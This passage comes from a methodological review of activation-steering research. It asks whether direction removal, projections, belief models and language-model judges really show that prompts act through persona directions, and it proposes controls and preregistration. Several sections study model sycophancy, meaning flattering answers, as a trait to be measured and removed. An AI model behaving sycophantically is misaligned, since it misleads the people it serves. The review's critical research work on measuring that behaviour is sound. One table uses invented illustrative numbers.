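They applied these tests to a direction computed as the difference in mean activations between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting the direction to its "unknown" value made the model decline much more often, but removing or restoring it had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the direction had a stronger effect, while setting or restoring it had weak effects. A direction that steers well can therefore contribute little to the model's usual behaviour. These tests compared two kinds of question, but the same design works for comparing one question with and without an instruction.

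Other published experiments that remove a direction differ mainly in their controls. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes a direction at all 80 layers of a model, since later layers could otherwise add it back. The behavior fell from 21 to 9 of 50 answers in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the text of most answers but preserved the behavior. A random direction is still a fairly weak control, because hidden states usually have only a small projection on it. For a sycophancy prompt, removing a formality direction would be a stricter control.

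*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that subtracting an analogy vector lowered a score for analogies from 3.22 to 2.41 on prompts that naturally invite them. However, the study used random vectors as controls for adding vectors and had no such controls for subtraction. Subtracting a fixed amount can also push the model below its unprompted level, which the formula above avoids.

Removing a direction can eliminate a behavior only if the model already shows it. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), removing a "pain" direction had no effect on behavior in 24 of 25 models, but the models had shown no distress to begin with. An instruction that reliably produces the behavior solves this problem.

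Answer length can complicate the result. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) compares removing empathy directions with removing five random ones. In the one case with a clear effect, a judge's empathy score fell largely because the answers changed in length. A separate classifier's score still fell, even when adjusted for length.

Removing a direction can also disrupt a model's answers in general. Kocielnik and colleagues removed their twelve surface-cue directions from the hidden states while steering the questionnaire answers. This eliminated the steering effect, whereas removing twelve random directions did not. But the removal also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may have disrupted how the models produce ratings. A test that removes a direction under a prompt should therefore also remove it without the prompt, to check whether removal alone changes the answers.

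In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing removal under new instructions. They computed a persona vector from answers under sycophantic and honest instructions, then trained Gemma-4-12B so that sycophantic instructions produced a lower projection on that vector just before the answer. On new questions with reworded instructions, their forgetting score rose only from 0.2 to 18.3 out of 100, and average sycophancy, which a judge rated from 0 to 4, fell from about 4.0 to 3.3.

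The score rose to 59.2 when the training also pulled the rest of the hidden state toward its value under the honest instruction. This suggests that much of the instruction's effect lies outside the one direction. However, the edit targeted one layer and the last token before the answer, so the model could still use the instruction directly at later tokens. Training also changes the weights and may have other effects, so the result is harder to interpret than one from removing the direction while the model runs.

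The same study shows how a broken model can appear to pass a removal test. Two other methods reached forgetting scores of about 74 and 75 for an impolite persona, but their answers were so incoherent that the judge could rate only 19 and 3 of 250, respectively. A removal test should report the quality of the answers and how many the judge could score.

### Predicting behavior from projections

If prompts really work by moving the model along a direction, the prompts that move it furthest should have the strongest effect. Mixing prompts with and without the trait can mislead in the same way as Nadaf's pooled tasks did, as these invented numbers show:

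| Prompt | Projection | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy prompt 1 | 6 | 80 |
| Sycophancy prompt 2 | 7 | 70 |
| Sycophancy prompt 3 | 8 | 75 |
| Neutral prompt 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Neutral prompt 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Neutral prompt 3 | 3 | 15 |

The correlation between projection and score is 0.92 across all six prompts but −0.5 within each group. The projection can be used to tell which prompts ask for sycophancy, which anyone could learn by reading them, but not which prompts work best.

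A similar difficulty arises when researchers weaken a prompt step by step. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) describes replacing relevant demonstrations with irrelevant ones while keeping the total at ten. The model's agreement with a task direction fell along with its accuracy (correlation 0.787). The direction came from the target answers rather than the demonstrations, which makes the comparison less circular. But both measures should fall as relevant demonstrations are removed, even if neither depends on the other, so comparing prompts with equal numbers of relevant demonstrations would be more informative.

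Some studies never compare projections with behavior. Karny and colleagues asked people who had designed chatbots to predict the chatbots' traits, and reported that they misjudged 11 of 15. But the "actual" trait levels were projections of the system prompts rather than ratings of what the chatbots wrote, so the people may have been right where their predictions and the projections disagreed.

A fair test could use 20 new sycophancy prompts in the same template. They should be about equally long, since Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts gave larger scores even when the meaning was the same. The researcher would record each prompt's projection before the answer begins, because projections averaged over the answer, such as those in Sun and Zhang's study, may just reflect altruistic or flattering text the model has already written. With 20 prompts, the correlation between projection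 and sycophancy has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. Projections onto a formality vector should predict sycophancy less well.

### Prompts and steering as changes to one belief

Bigelow and colleagues' belief model tests whether prompts and steering have related effects without measuring any angle between them. For a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a persona, they write:

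log odds of the persona's answer = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of demonstrations in the prompt, b is the model's initial leaning, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. The parameters γ and α describe how demonstrations add evidence with diminishing returns.

Suppose a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without demonstrations or steering, the log odds are −4, which is a probability of 2%. Steering with m = 2 raises the probability to 12%. Nine demonstrations alone add √9 = 3 to the log odds, for a probability of 27%, and the same steering then raises the probability to 73%. Steering adds 2 to the log odds in both cases, but it raises the probability by 10 points without demonstrations and by 46 points with them.

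The equation also predicts how many demonstrations it takes to make the persona's answer the more likely one. In the example, this crossover point is 16 demonstrations without steering and four with it. Bigelow and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and observed crossover points. Like their correlation of 0.98 for answer probabilities, this is for held-out steering strengths.

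The way the vectors were built doesn't guarantee these results, and a simple push toward "yes" can't explain them, since the persona answered "yes" to only half of the statements. But most of the held-out strengths would lie between strengths used in the fit, where many smooth curves would predict well. A harder test would be to fit only the results for steering without demonstrations and demonstrations without steering, then predict every combination of the two.

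Two effects can also add in log odds without sharing a direction. This happens if two separate pathways each raise the output score of the same answer by a fixed amount. The result is good evidence that demonstrations and steering serve a similar function, but weaker evidence that they share a mechanism. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many questions, and the pattern did not hold when steering was too strong. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

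Longer answers are also harder to interpret. Zhu and Zhu found that steering only briefly at the start, sometimes at a single token, often produced much of the effect of steering throughout. Brief steering may leave a lasting belief-like state, or the model may just continue in the style of the words it has already written, and their behavioral tests can't distinguish the two. Bigelow and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the probability of a single "yes" or "no".

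### Judges and pass marks

Behavioral scores often come from another language model acting as a judge. If the same judge helped make the vector, its errors can affect both the vector and the scores. For example, a judge might mistake warm wording for altruism. If it filters the answers used to compute an altruism vector, the vector will partly represent warm wording. Steering with that vector then produces warmer answers, which the judge rates as more altruistic even if the model gives nothing to others.

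Sun and Zhang acknowledge that this could affect their study, in which GPT-4.1-mini had both roles. But they also recorded what the model did in their games. Steering toward altruism raised its average gift in one game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, which is hard to attribute to the judge. In a game about making amends, the strongest steering tripled the altruism ratings but raised the amount offered by only half. Steering with a forgiveness vector raised the ratings in several games while making the model's choices less forgiving.

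The persona-forgetting study has the same overlap, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash both filtered the training answers and scored the final ones. A different judge for the final scores would help, although two language models may share some biases. Che and Li checked their judge against two people's labels for 574 answers and found a balanced accuracy of 0.94. The best solution is to measure an outcome that needs no judgment, such as the amount of money given, where the task allows it.

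Researchers also have many opportunities to adjust a behavioural test after seeing the results. To limit them, Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, fixed their predictions and pass marks in a version-controlled file before scoring any held-out cases. They studied sign errors in mathematical solutions, using 1,000 cases to choose layers and directions and keeping 2,253 others for testing.

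Of 29 preregistered checks, 23 passed, and the six failures were reported. Subtracting the chosen direction corrected 13 of 14 held-out errors of one kind in Llama-3.3-70B but hardly any in Phi-4, where the sign seemed to come from an equally well-defined group of layers. Phi-4 could easily have been left out if the list of models and checks had not been fixed in advance.

For a sycophancy prompt, the researcher could fix the vector, layer, test prompts, judge and pass mark in advance. The pass mark could be that removing the vector's direction eliminates at least half of the prompt's effect, while removing the formality direction eliminates less than a tenth. It needs a realistic baseline. In the month-shift experiment, thresholds from randomly generated vectors were about 150 times too low for two tests and 100 times too high for another, compared with thresholds from shuffling the real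 vectors. Preregistration doesn't fix a circular comparison, because the result is settled before anyone chooses a pass mark.
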